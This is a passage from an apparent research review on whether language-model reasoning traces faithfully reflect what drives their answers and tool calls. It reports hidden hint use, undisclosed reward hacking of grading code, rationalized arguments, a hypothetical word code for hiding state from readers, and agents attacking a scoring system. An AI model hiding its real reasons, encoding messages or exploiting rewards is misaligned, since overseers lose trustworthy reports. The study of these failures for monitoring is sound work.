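Many of an agent's actions are too easy for the argument from necessity to apply. After fine-tuning, the small language model in Berseth's grid-world games did as well without reasoning as with it, and the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied planned its routes without writing any text. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning either. The range of such actions is also growing. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,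 Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of task a model can complete without a reasoning trace has doubled roughly every year.

Agents can also get around the limit in a way that a model answering a single question cannot. An agent that has lost track of a lock can often check the file, and the result comes back as text in its next prompt. It can use a calculator or a file of notes in the same way. A long task can therefore require a great deal of serial computation while each decision is easy. The intermediate results would still be visible in the agent's log, but they might be in its commands and observations rather than in its reasoning. This makes the agent easier to monitor but does little to show that its reasoning traces are faithful.

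### Words that carry something else

The tokens of a trace can also help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Mouseli and Moayedi cite Pfau and colleagues (2024), who showed that filler can sometimes replace the content of reasoning.

The argument from serial depth can be partly answered. If the model writes a dot regardless of what it has computed, reading the dot back gives the early layers no new information. A row of dots allows more parallel computation but doesn't carry results from late layers back to early ones. Filler might therefore help a model count toggles, where a parallel shortcut exists, but it shouldn't be enough for the model to track a long history of events that depend on one another.

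A code would be harder to rule out. A model could write "so" whenever gamma was locked and "thus" whenever it was unlocked, in a paragraph about something else. The state of the lock would then pass through the text, as the theory requires, but a reader would miss it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can hide computation this way without detection. There is empirical reason to doubt that current models do so, since they were trained on human writing and struggled in the tests that gave them a reason to hide something.

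### Necessary text with a false reason

Even when a model needs its trace and uses words in the ordinary way, the reason it gives can be false. Suppose the file agent correctly works out that alpha and beta are unlocked, then writes that it will archive beta first because beta is the older file. It may have needed to write down the lock states, but it did not need the remark about age, which could be false even if every lock state is right. The agent might pick whichever file the prompt mentioned last.

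The argument from necessity applies best to calculations, but people who ask why an agent acted often want to know its goal. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a trace could contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stayed hidden. Their best reply is that if a goal takes elaborate planning, some of that planning should appear in the text. This reply doesn't cover a simple preference for one file over another, which takes no planning.

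Even for calculations, the text may show less than it seems to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a token as a snapshot of part of a computation, not the procedure that produced it. "Gamma is unlocked" records a result that the model may have reached by applying the rules or by guessing. Editing that sentence would show whether the next command depends on it, but not how the model reached the result.

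## The case that the reasoning is a rationalization

Some researchers think a language model's reasoning trace is often a justification for an action that something else has already determined, much as people can usually find respectable reasons for a decision they have already made. Models learned to write from human text, which contains good arguments for almost any conclusion, so a model can produce a convincing case for an action regardless of what caused it.

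To test this view, researchers need to know a true cause of the model's choice, so they usually plant one in the prompt.

### Hints in the prompt

Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. The models then often chose B even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The pattern never appeared in the reasoning traces, which contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

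In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a larger version at Anthropic on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to Anthropic's summary, some hints were fairly neutral, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favored a certain option, or an answer hidden in made-up metadata. The researchers designed others to be more worrying. In one, they told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use it.

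The researchers checked whether a model used a hint by comparing its answers with and without it. Suppose the model answers D to the plain question and C once the prompt contains a hint pointing to C. Nothing else in the prompt has changed, so the hint is probably the reason. Some answers would change by chance because the model samples its text, but random changes should also go to the other options. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the models switched to the hinted option more often than to a different one, even when the hint was wrong.

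The researchers then checked how often the trace mentioned a hint that the model had used.

| Type of hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All hints | 25% | 39% |
| The more worrying hints, on average | 20% | 29% |
| "Unauthorized access" and similar | 41% | 19% |

R1 disclosed hints more often than Claude overall but less often when they involved unauthorized access, so neither model's overall rate holds for every kind of hint. The rate also depends on how it is measured. Barez and colleagues cite another study, by Chua and Evans, in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, mentioned them only 7% of the time. Learning to reason at length seems to make models mention hints more often, though still far from reliably.

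The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Traces also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. This may not count against the argument from necessity, since a question can be hard because it requires obscure knowledge rather than long reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that none of the questions was hard enough to require a trace.

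Models released since then still follow planted hints. Newer Claude models switch to a wrong hinted answer less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and they mention wrong hints more often than right ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mention them. But for most of these models, outsiders can read only a summary of the trace, which may omit a mention of the hint. The disclosure rate also depends on which model judges the traces. An older judge produces a rate for R1 close to the one Chen and colleagues published, while a newer judge finds far more disclosure in the same text.

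Asking models about hints doesn't fully solve the problem either. Models often say they noticed a hint when asked directly afterwards, but telling them to report all hints also leads them to report hints that don't exist.

### Omission and falsehood

The main reply to these experiments relies on Zaman and Srivastava's distinction between omitting a cause and stating a false one. They ran the hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the traces failed it for every combination of model, dataset and hint. They then replaced each failing trace with an ellipsis, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one. So some traces that never mentioned the hint still affected the answer.

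A hint can also influence the model's answer through the trace without being mentioned there. A hint toward C might lead the model to write an argument for C, and that argument might then lead it to choose C. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of the hint's effect worked this way. This is evidence that the trace affects the answer, but not that the reason it states is the real one. The same pattern would appear in a self-driving car that always does what its trace recommends, but whose trace cites a tree when the real cause was the car ahead.

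In their other experiment, they sampled many traces for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this probability rose to close to 0.9 with 16 traces. They take the rise as a sign that single traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since they reason that extra samples would not help a truly unfaithful model.

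That inference seems too generous. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces would reach

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

Someone reading an agent's log has one trace per action, not 16, and would miss the hint roughly seven times in eight. The other two models stayed below 0.5 on the professor hint. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or was a black square marking an option.

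Leaving out a cause is still different from saying something false, but the distinction is less helpful here. The test counts only answers that the hint changed, so the omitted cause was usually the one that decided the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava make a stronger objection when they argue against treating the hint test as a general measure of faithfulness. The test catches one kind of failure, but *FaithCoT-Bench* describes another, the spurious reasoning chain, whose steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. A trace could pass the hint test by mentioning the hint and still contain five lines of algebra that played no part in the choice. The test also detects only causes that researchers thought to plant.

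### Shortcuts that earn reward

Chen and colleagues suspected that training on harder problems would make a model rely more on its trace, and so mention hints more often. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with outcome reward on difficult math and coding problems. Relative to its starting level, the disclosure rate at first rose by 63% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 41% on GPQA, a harder set in the sciences. It then leveled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training.

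Researchers also trained a model in environments with a deliberately faulty reward. Each prompt contained a clue to a wrong answer, such as a piece of code from the grading program, and the model earned its reward by giving that wrong answer. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts. In most of the environments, its reasoning traces mentioned using the clue less than 2% of the time.

Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk: red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity. A clue in the prompt points to fish. The trace contains a long argument for fish and no mention of the clue. This is worse than only omitting the clue, because the argument presents a false cause of the answer in place of the true one. In other cases the trace favored the right answer until the end, then switched without justification.

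Outcome reward didn't discourage this, since the model would have earned the same reward whether its trace gave an argument for fish or showed it openly copying the grading code. But equal reward doesn't explain why disclosure was so rare.

This result limits what an investigator can learn from a trace that mentions no shortcut. Suppose the investigator thinks it equally likely that a policy did or didn't exploit its reward, and that the policy never reports an exploit it didn't use. If it reports real exploits 2% of the time, a trace that mentions none lowers the probability of an exploit from 50% to

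0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.5%

With Claude's 25% rate for hints, the figure would be about 43%. A trace that mentions an exploit would still be strong evidence that the policy cheats, but a trace that doesn't mention one may be nearly useless for showing that it doesn't cheat.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, by contrast, discussed the scoring program openly in their traces. One likely reason is that they had to plan an intrusion over many steps, whereas the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment only had to copy a letter. If so, undisclosed exploitation is most likely where the exploit is easy. That would still include many cases in reinforcement learning, where a policy may meet the same flaw thousands of times.

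### Rationalization without a planted hint

Critics often call the hint experiments artificial, and Anthropic itself calls its scenarios somewhat contrived. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behavior in ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then swapped the two and asked again, so that the correct answer was yes to one question and no to the other.

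In one pair of questions, the model was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When the places were swapped, the same reasoning should have led to yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these traces, it didn't compare hemispheres and instead argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each trace looks reasonable on its own, and the model's change of standards is visible only when the traces are compared.

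Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned toward yes or toward no across all questions of that type, and the correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
| --- | --- |
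| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 2 of 4,834 pairs in Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment, yet it left out the hint about 75% of the time in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues counted only the cases in which a hidden influence had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the many in which there was no strong bias. Together, the results suggest that unprompted rationalization of this kind is rare in good reasoning models, but they provide little evidence about how often such a model would disclose a bias when it does have one.

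The cause of the inconsistency is also uncertain. Rewording a question might make a model recall different facts and reason honestly from them. Arcuschin and colleagues found that in the typical model, about 18% of the unfaithful pairs kept the facts the same and changed only the argument, which faulty recall can't explain. In about 52%, only the facts changed, for instance when a model gave a film two different release dates. They think this looks like selective use of facts, partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. After they removed more of the ambiguous questions, the range of unfaithfulness rates across models fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%.

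Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, a university-level competition problem that asks for every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. For n = 2, the model tried a single set of values, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n of 2 or more. Its final answer, n = 1, was correct. When the researchers showed this reasoning step to the same model in a separate conversation, it judged the step invalid.

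If the model did guess from one example, the trace faithfully shows the guess. The claim of a "careful examination" is unfaithful, because no such examination appears in the text. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are better for identifying answers to distrust than for certifying answers as sound.

### Why words and computation might diverge

Barez and colleagues argue that we should expect such failures when sequential text describes a parallel computation. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model might recall the answer, recognize an entry in the eight times table and compute the division, all at the same time. A trace that shows long division describes at most one of these processes.

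The parallel routes can also be redundant. Barez and colleagues give an example from earlier work in which a model explains that √144 is 12 because 12 × 12 = 144, but still answers 12 if an experimenter deletes that step. They also describe models that correct mistakes without saying so. In their illustration, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next line. The written steps would not lead to the answer, so the model must have done some of the computation outside the text.

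If a model has several ways to reach 12, each sufficient on its own, then a trace that names one of them is incomplete but may well be true. The silent correction is stronger evidence of rationalization, because the text contains a step that the model evidently did not use. Both examples involve short calculations, so they provide less evidence about tasks that need long chains of dependent steps.

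Barez and colleagues would let people keep using traces, but they want separate evidence, such as interventions on the text or on the activations, before anyone relies on a trace in a setting like medicine or driving. They imagine a car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign, while the trace lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the trace would look for the fault in detection rather than classification.

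### Tokens without a dependable meaning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object even to the words "reasoning" and "thinking", and prefer "intermediate tokens". In their view, these tokens make a correct solution more likely, but nothing guarantees that they have the same meaning for the model as for a reader.

Their clearest evidence comes from mazes. They trained transformers on examples that each contained a maze, a record of a search for a way through it, and the resulting path. The search used A*, a standard algorithm with exact rules, so a program could check whether the search record that a model wrote was valid. Whether the record was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

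They then trained other models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the search from a different one. The records no longer described the maze they were paired with, but these models found correct paths about as well as the earlier ones. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Kambhampati and colleagues infer that the models benefited from a consistent pattern in the data rather than from the meaning of the records. Further training with GRPO made the models with swapped records more accurate, but the validity of the records they wrote stayed very low.

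This result does not seem limited to models like these, which never learned human language and whose tokens therefore had no ordinary meaning to lose. Kambhampati and colleagues report a similar result for pretrained Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned the models on questions with correct answers, giving some models correct intermediate steps and others incorrect ones. The models trained on incorrect steps did better.

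This is strong evidence that text can be functional without being true, but weaker evidence about models not trained on mismatched text. Korbak and colleagues argued that pretraining gives words their usual meanings by default, and an experiment that deliberately breaks that connection can't show how often it breaks on its own. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude only that intermediate tokens need not have a meaning people can interpret, and that any they do have could be a coincidence.

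Kambhampati and colleagues also worry about how reasoning traces affect readers. In one of their studies, people who could not check an answer themselves saw it either alone or with the model's trace or a summary of the trace. Seeing the trace or summary made them more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues would rather have people or programs verify the solution directly. That is good advice when a solution can be checked, but verification doesn't show why an agent chose an action or what it would do in a slightly different situation.

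Even on this view, an agent's tool calls have a definite meaning. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish the trace from tool calls, which an outside program must be able to interpret. They describe a tool call as a commitment to the environment that the agent may not be able to reverse.

### Thoughts in ReAct agents

In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, the same group (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) tested whether an agent's thoughts are responsible for its success. They returned to ReAct, in which the prompt contains worked examples that mix thoughts with actions. They changed one feature of the examples at a time and measured how often agents completed household tasks in ALFWorld. In the placebo version, the thoughts contained only general encouragement to take a deep breath and work step by step.

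| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions only, no thoughts | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| Thoughts mixed with actions (ReAct) | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts at the start | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Placebo thoughts | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| ReAct, but both examples show a different type of task | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

The choice of examples had by far the largest effect. When both examples showed a different type of task from the one the agent faced, such as heating an object rather than cleaning one, every model nearly always failed. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly imitating similar examples, and that the thoughts don't explain ReAct's success.

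Their results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. GPT-4 did much better without any thoughts, and better with the placebo than with the real ones. But Claude Opus went from 34 successes in 60 tasks to 18 when the placebo replaced the real thoughts, and GPT-3.5 Instruct also got worse. The content of the thoughts seems to have mattered for those two models. The same experiments on WebShop add little, because every version succeeded less than 10% of the time.

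The study also reports that GPT-3.5 Instruct's next action after a thought was invalid in the game about 40% of the time, compared with about 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. An invalid action doesn't necessarily contradict the thought, since an agent may intend to pick up a bottle but phrase the command wrongly. Still, these rates show that a sensible thought didn't guarantee a valid action.

These early models copied a style of thought from their prompts and had not been trained with reward to use it. The experiments also test whether thoughts are functional, not whether they are faithful, so the placebo result is only indirect evidence about faithfulness. When an agent does equally well with empty thoughts, its actions probably didn't depend on the content of the real ones.

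### From answers to actions

Apart from the ReAct study, nearly all of this evidence comes from question answering. A multiple-choice question has a few options, a single step and no consequences. An agent's task differs in ways that could make its reasoning more or less faithful. A long task may require the agent to write out more of its planning, but it also gives the agent more observations, any of which could influence it the way a hint does.

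The hint test would carry over easily to the driving policy. Researchers could run the same scene with and without a vehicle swerving ahead, keep the cases in which the car changed lanes only when that vehicle was present, and count how often the trace mentioned it. A low count would show that the trace often omits a real cause of the policy's actions. It would not show whether the policy chose the lane before writing the trace, or whether a different trace would have kept the car where it was.

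Supporters of reasoning traces accept that models leave out causes of their actions, and most critics accept that the text sometimes affects the result. They disagree about whether the action is already settled when the model starts to write, whether the action follows the reasoning in the trace, and whether training strengthens or weakens the link between the trace and the action.

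## Is the action settled before the reasoning is written?

An action is settled before the trace is written if nothing the model is likely to write would change it. In the earlier formula, this means that the probability of the action given prompt o and trace z is about the same for every trace the model is likely to produce from that prompt.

An action can be predictable without being settled. Suppose policy A, which acts on the word in its trace, faces a door with a large padlock and almost always writes "locked". Anyone who sees the padlock can predict that the policy will probably fetch the key. The trace still determines the action, because overwriting "locked" with "open" would usually stop the policy from fetching the key. Most research on early decisions begins with prediction, which isn't enough to show that an action was settled.

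### Predicting a tool call

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the choice of whether to call a tool, which agents make constantly. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. In the first, When2Call, the model gets a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that it can't help. The second set, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that fit none of the tools.

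The researchers recorded each model's activations just before its first reasoning token and trained probes to predict whether the model would later call a tool. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a tool call than to a randomly chosen case without one. For example, if three cases with a call score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without one score 0.5 and 0.2, the case with a call scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A probe that always predicts the more common outcome also gets 0.5, even though its accuracy can be high.

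Before the models wrote any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. It dipped at around 5% of the way through the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The dip could mean that the models' choice of action became less settled, or that their activations at that point mostly represented the words they were writing. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the early prediction was wrong or the model's choice changed during the reasoning.

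### Steering the choice

To test whether this early information affects the action, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models. They averaged the activations before reasoning over cases with a tool call (μ₊) and over cases without one (μ₋), and took the difference as a direction:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, h′ is the steered version, and α sets the strength. If a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) before calls and (1, 2) otherwise, v would be (2, −1). Steering with α = 1 would then move the non-call average, (1, 2), to the call average, (3, 1). A negative α steers away from a call. The researchers used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, and up to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. Taken literally, the formula adds many times the difference between the two averages at these strengths.

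They steered 100 new cases in each direction and put the overall range of flipped choices at 7–79%. The strongest settings gave these rates:

| Model and requests | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices, so the other flips were not just a result of disturbing the model.

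In one case, a user says "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. The probe assigned a tool call a probability of 0.16, and without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play songs. With steering, the model still writes in its trace that the request is about playing music, not volume. It then writes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100, and does so.

Two other language models compared the steered responses with the originals. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 of the induced calls. In 53 of these, the trace included an invented fact, value or user intention that supported the call, and in the other five it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it. In 18 of 27 suppressed calls, the main change was longer and more hesitant reasoning. For example, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model's reasoning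 kept returning to the fact that the user hadn't named a state, and the model ended up not searching. "Rationalization" describes the induced calls well, but many of the suppressed ones look more like indecision.

### What the evidence leaves open

The prompt alone can make it easy to predict whether a model will call a tool. If the tool list is empty, no call is possible. If someone asks for the weather and the only tool sends email, a program that just compares words could probably predict the outcome. To find out what the activations add, researchers need a text-only baseline, which is a classifier that gets only the prompt. Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report one. Their probes show that the relevant information was present before the reasoning, but some or all of it may have summarized an obvious request rather than reflected a choice.

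The researchers calculated the steering direction from activations before the trace, but they applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The steering could therefore have changed the trace, which then changed the action. The "Baby Shark" trace contains the argument that leads to the call, so policy A would have looked the same under this kind of steering.

The trace may have affected the choice to call a tool. On When2Call, the strongest steering suppressed 49% of Qwen3-4B's calls in reasoning mode but only 18% in direct mode, and it induced calls at a rate of 62% in reasoning mode compared with 29% in direct mode. If the choice had been fixed before the trace, we might expect steering to work about as well without one. However, steering also acts on many more tokens when there is a trace, so this evidence is only suggestive.

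Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, intervened much more precisely. They built pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Qwen3-8B called a file-saving tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the paired requests at layer 24, at the last token of the prompt, and added it only at that point. This induced a tool call in all 200 new "discuss"-type requests, and subtracting it suppressed all 200 calls. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, the same addition induced a call on 70% of turns where the model would have replied in text, while a random change of equal size induced none.

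This is good evidence that a compact internal state can control a tool call before the model writes anything. But Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in direct mode, where the first output token is the decision. The model had to settle its choice by then, and it wrote no reasoning trace beforehand that could have changed that choice.

They also found that the instructions on how to format a tool call gave the model a strong default to make one. Neutral requests led to a call with a probability of about 0.85, while verbs such as "discuss" suppressed the default and cut the probability to 0.004. With the format instructions alone, the probability was close to 1 for both kinds of request. If this default also operates in reasoning mode, a trace could explain why a tool is useful but omit much of the reason the model called it.

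### An assistant that decides while it writes

Mendi and Bent did include a text-only baseline, and their results suggest the opposite. Their assistant decides when to speak in a group conversation. They compared the base model, Qwen3-8B, in reasoning mode with a version they had fine-tuned to output the decision directly.

| Policy | AUROC from the text alone | AUROC from activations before any output | AUROC from activations after reasoning |
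| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, reasoning mode | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Model trained to decide directly | 0.621 | 0.997 | – |

For the reasoning policy, activations before the trace predicted the decision barely better than a simple classifier based on the words in the conversation. The difference of 0.033 is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the trace, then jumped at the end.

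The final figure of 0.976 is less informative than the flat stretch before it, because by the end the trace may have stated the decision and the probe could be picking that up. The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with the model making a decision at the start and then spending several hundred words defending it. The probe could have missed an early decision, but it easily found one in the model trained to decide directly.

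The test of the flat stretch used only 196 cases, built from three-line conversations. On complete conversations, Mendi and Bent did find a modest early signal beyond the text baseline, but the decision was still much easier to predict after reasoning.

Each conversation called for one of five types of contribution, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. A probe on the model's activations identified the type with a balanced accuracy of 51% before reasoning and 34% afterwards. Guessing would give 20%, and probes trained on shuffled labels got about 29%. The model seems to encode the kind of situation before it writes its reasoning, and to select its action while writing.

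The model's stated reason may also form during the trace. Mendi and Bent looked at 89 cases where the base model's trace named a different type of contribution from the one in the dataset. Before reasoning, a probe's prediction matched the stated type in 26% of these cases and the dataset's type in 35%, so there was no sign that the stated reason was already settled. After reasoning, the figures were 40% and 20%. The labels are unreliable, though, and two people who classified the reasons in 120 traces chose the same category only 38% of the time.

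### Reasoning as a change of policy

Turning off this assistant's reasoning doesn't reveal what it had decided before reasoning, because the base model follows a different policy in each mode. In direct mode, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent and missed 2.6% of the good opportunities to speak. In reasoning mode, those rates were 23.2% and 57.9%.

The same problem affects experiments that cut the trace short. When Mendi and Bent cut traces off halfway and asked for a decision, 27.7% of decisions changed. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. In nearly all the changed decisions, the model switched to speaking, which is what it does in direct mode. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the reasoning format rather than from removing the text.

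Keeping the first half of the real trace preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the decisions than filler did. This difference measures what the words contributed, and it is modest but statistically reliable. The probes could not detect the decision at the halfway point, so the first half seems to have contained considerations that only later led to a decision.

Mendi and Bent then tried to train the model to depend more on its reasoning. They used GRPO with this reward:

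r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The term "dep" is 1 if finishing the trace leads to a different decision from cutting it short, and 0 otherwise. A right decision that depended on the rest of the trace therefore earned 1.3 instead of 1.

Training with the new reward didn't increase the advantage of real reasoning over filler, which was 12.6 points before training and between 6.3 and 11.0 points after it in three separate runs. With a reward for correct decisions alone, the advantage ranged from −7.0 to 11.0 points, so chance differences between runs were larger than any effect of the new reward. A likely explanation for the failure is that "dep" doesn't include a comparison with filler, so a policy can get the bonus if its decisions depend on having some kind of trace, whatever the trace contains.

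The decisions also didn't clearly improve under either reward. One obstacle was that in about 15 of every 16 groups, all the rollouts got the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal. Larger and more varied groups reduced that share to about 3 in 16, but performance still plateaued at the same level.

The most accurate trained policy decided directly, without writing any reasoning to inspect. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights speaking and silence equally, fell from 0.620 to 0.367 when it was made to reason. The base model scored 0.536 in reasoning mode.

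### Easy and hard questions

The two tool-use and conversation studies differ in many ways, so experiments that vary the question but keep the method the same are helpful. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five fairly small models on four tasks with two possible answers. They trained probes on activations from just before the trace. They also replaced correct traces with an ellipsis or with a version edited to support the wrong answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

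| Task | AUROC before the trace | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging whether sports sentences are plausible | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The early probes did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning tended to help most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65.4% of deductions right without written reasoning and 89.6% with it. Its accuracy on anachronisms barely changed.

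An anachronism question might mention someone at the battle of Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone. The model's answer to such questions is almost perfectly predictable before it writes the trace, and the model rarely needs the trace to give that answer. Yet a misleading trace changed the answer more than half the time in every model. The early answer behaves like a default that the model keeps unless the trace supports a different one.

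The ellipsis results for logical deduction are harder to explain. If the models formed their answers during the trace, removing it should have changed many of those answers, but it changed at most 20%. The models may have been able to work out many of the answers when they had to respond, so the results don't show that they had settled on them before writing the trace.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models, and they too kept steering throughout the trace and the final answer. This often flipped answers, and did so more effectively than steering in random directions. In one case, a model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi. When steered, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and accepted the sentence. Other steered traces stated true premises and drew the opposite conclusion. One said that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement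 "Limes is the cheapest" to be implausible. These traces suggest that steering can affect the answer without first changing the argument, but they may only show that it affected the final words directly. In a sample of 200 flipped answers, the largest group (108) had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like damaged reasoning than rationalization.

Larger reasoning models show a similar split between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. At each point in a trace, they used a probe to predict the final answer from the activations so far, and another language model to identify which answer, if any, the text so far had indicated. They also cut traces off and made the model answer immediately.

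On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe could often predict the model's answer long before the text indicated it. When asked about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had predicted the model's final answer with over 90% confidence from the start. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the answer became predictable from the activations and from the text at a similar pace.

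Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in pace between the reader and the probe. A score near 0 means each stretch of text adds about as much for the reader as for the probe.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but its text doesn't show this. The label may be too harsh, because rechecking a confident answer can be worthwhile. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that fitted an old version of the language. The model then wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the probe's prediction and the text switched to a different answer. Someone who stopped the model at 90% would have thought the answer was settled.

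Stopping early usually reduced accuracy very little, though. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. Visible changes of direction, such as backtracking, were less than half as common in traces where the probe was confident throughout. These changes seem to reflect real uncertainty more often than a habit of sounding thoughtful.

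Larger models' answers to the same MMLU questions were predictable earlier in the trace than smaller models' answers. How easy a question is depends on the model, so stronger models will probably settle more of their decisions early.

### Readable is not the same as used

In several experiments, models apparently failed to act on information that a probe could read from their activations.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool. Before the model produced any output, the probes predicted this with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models. They also worked well within the easy, medium and hard groups of tasks, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. Yet the models called tools far more than they needed to. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most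 of which it could have solved without tools.

The researchers then started the model's response with a sentence chosen using the probe, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Tool calls fell by 38%, while accuracy fell by only 1.7%. The information had a large effect on the choice once it was in the text, although it had little effect while it was in the activations.

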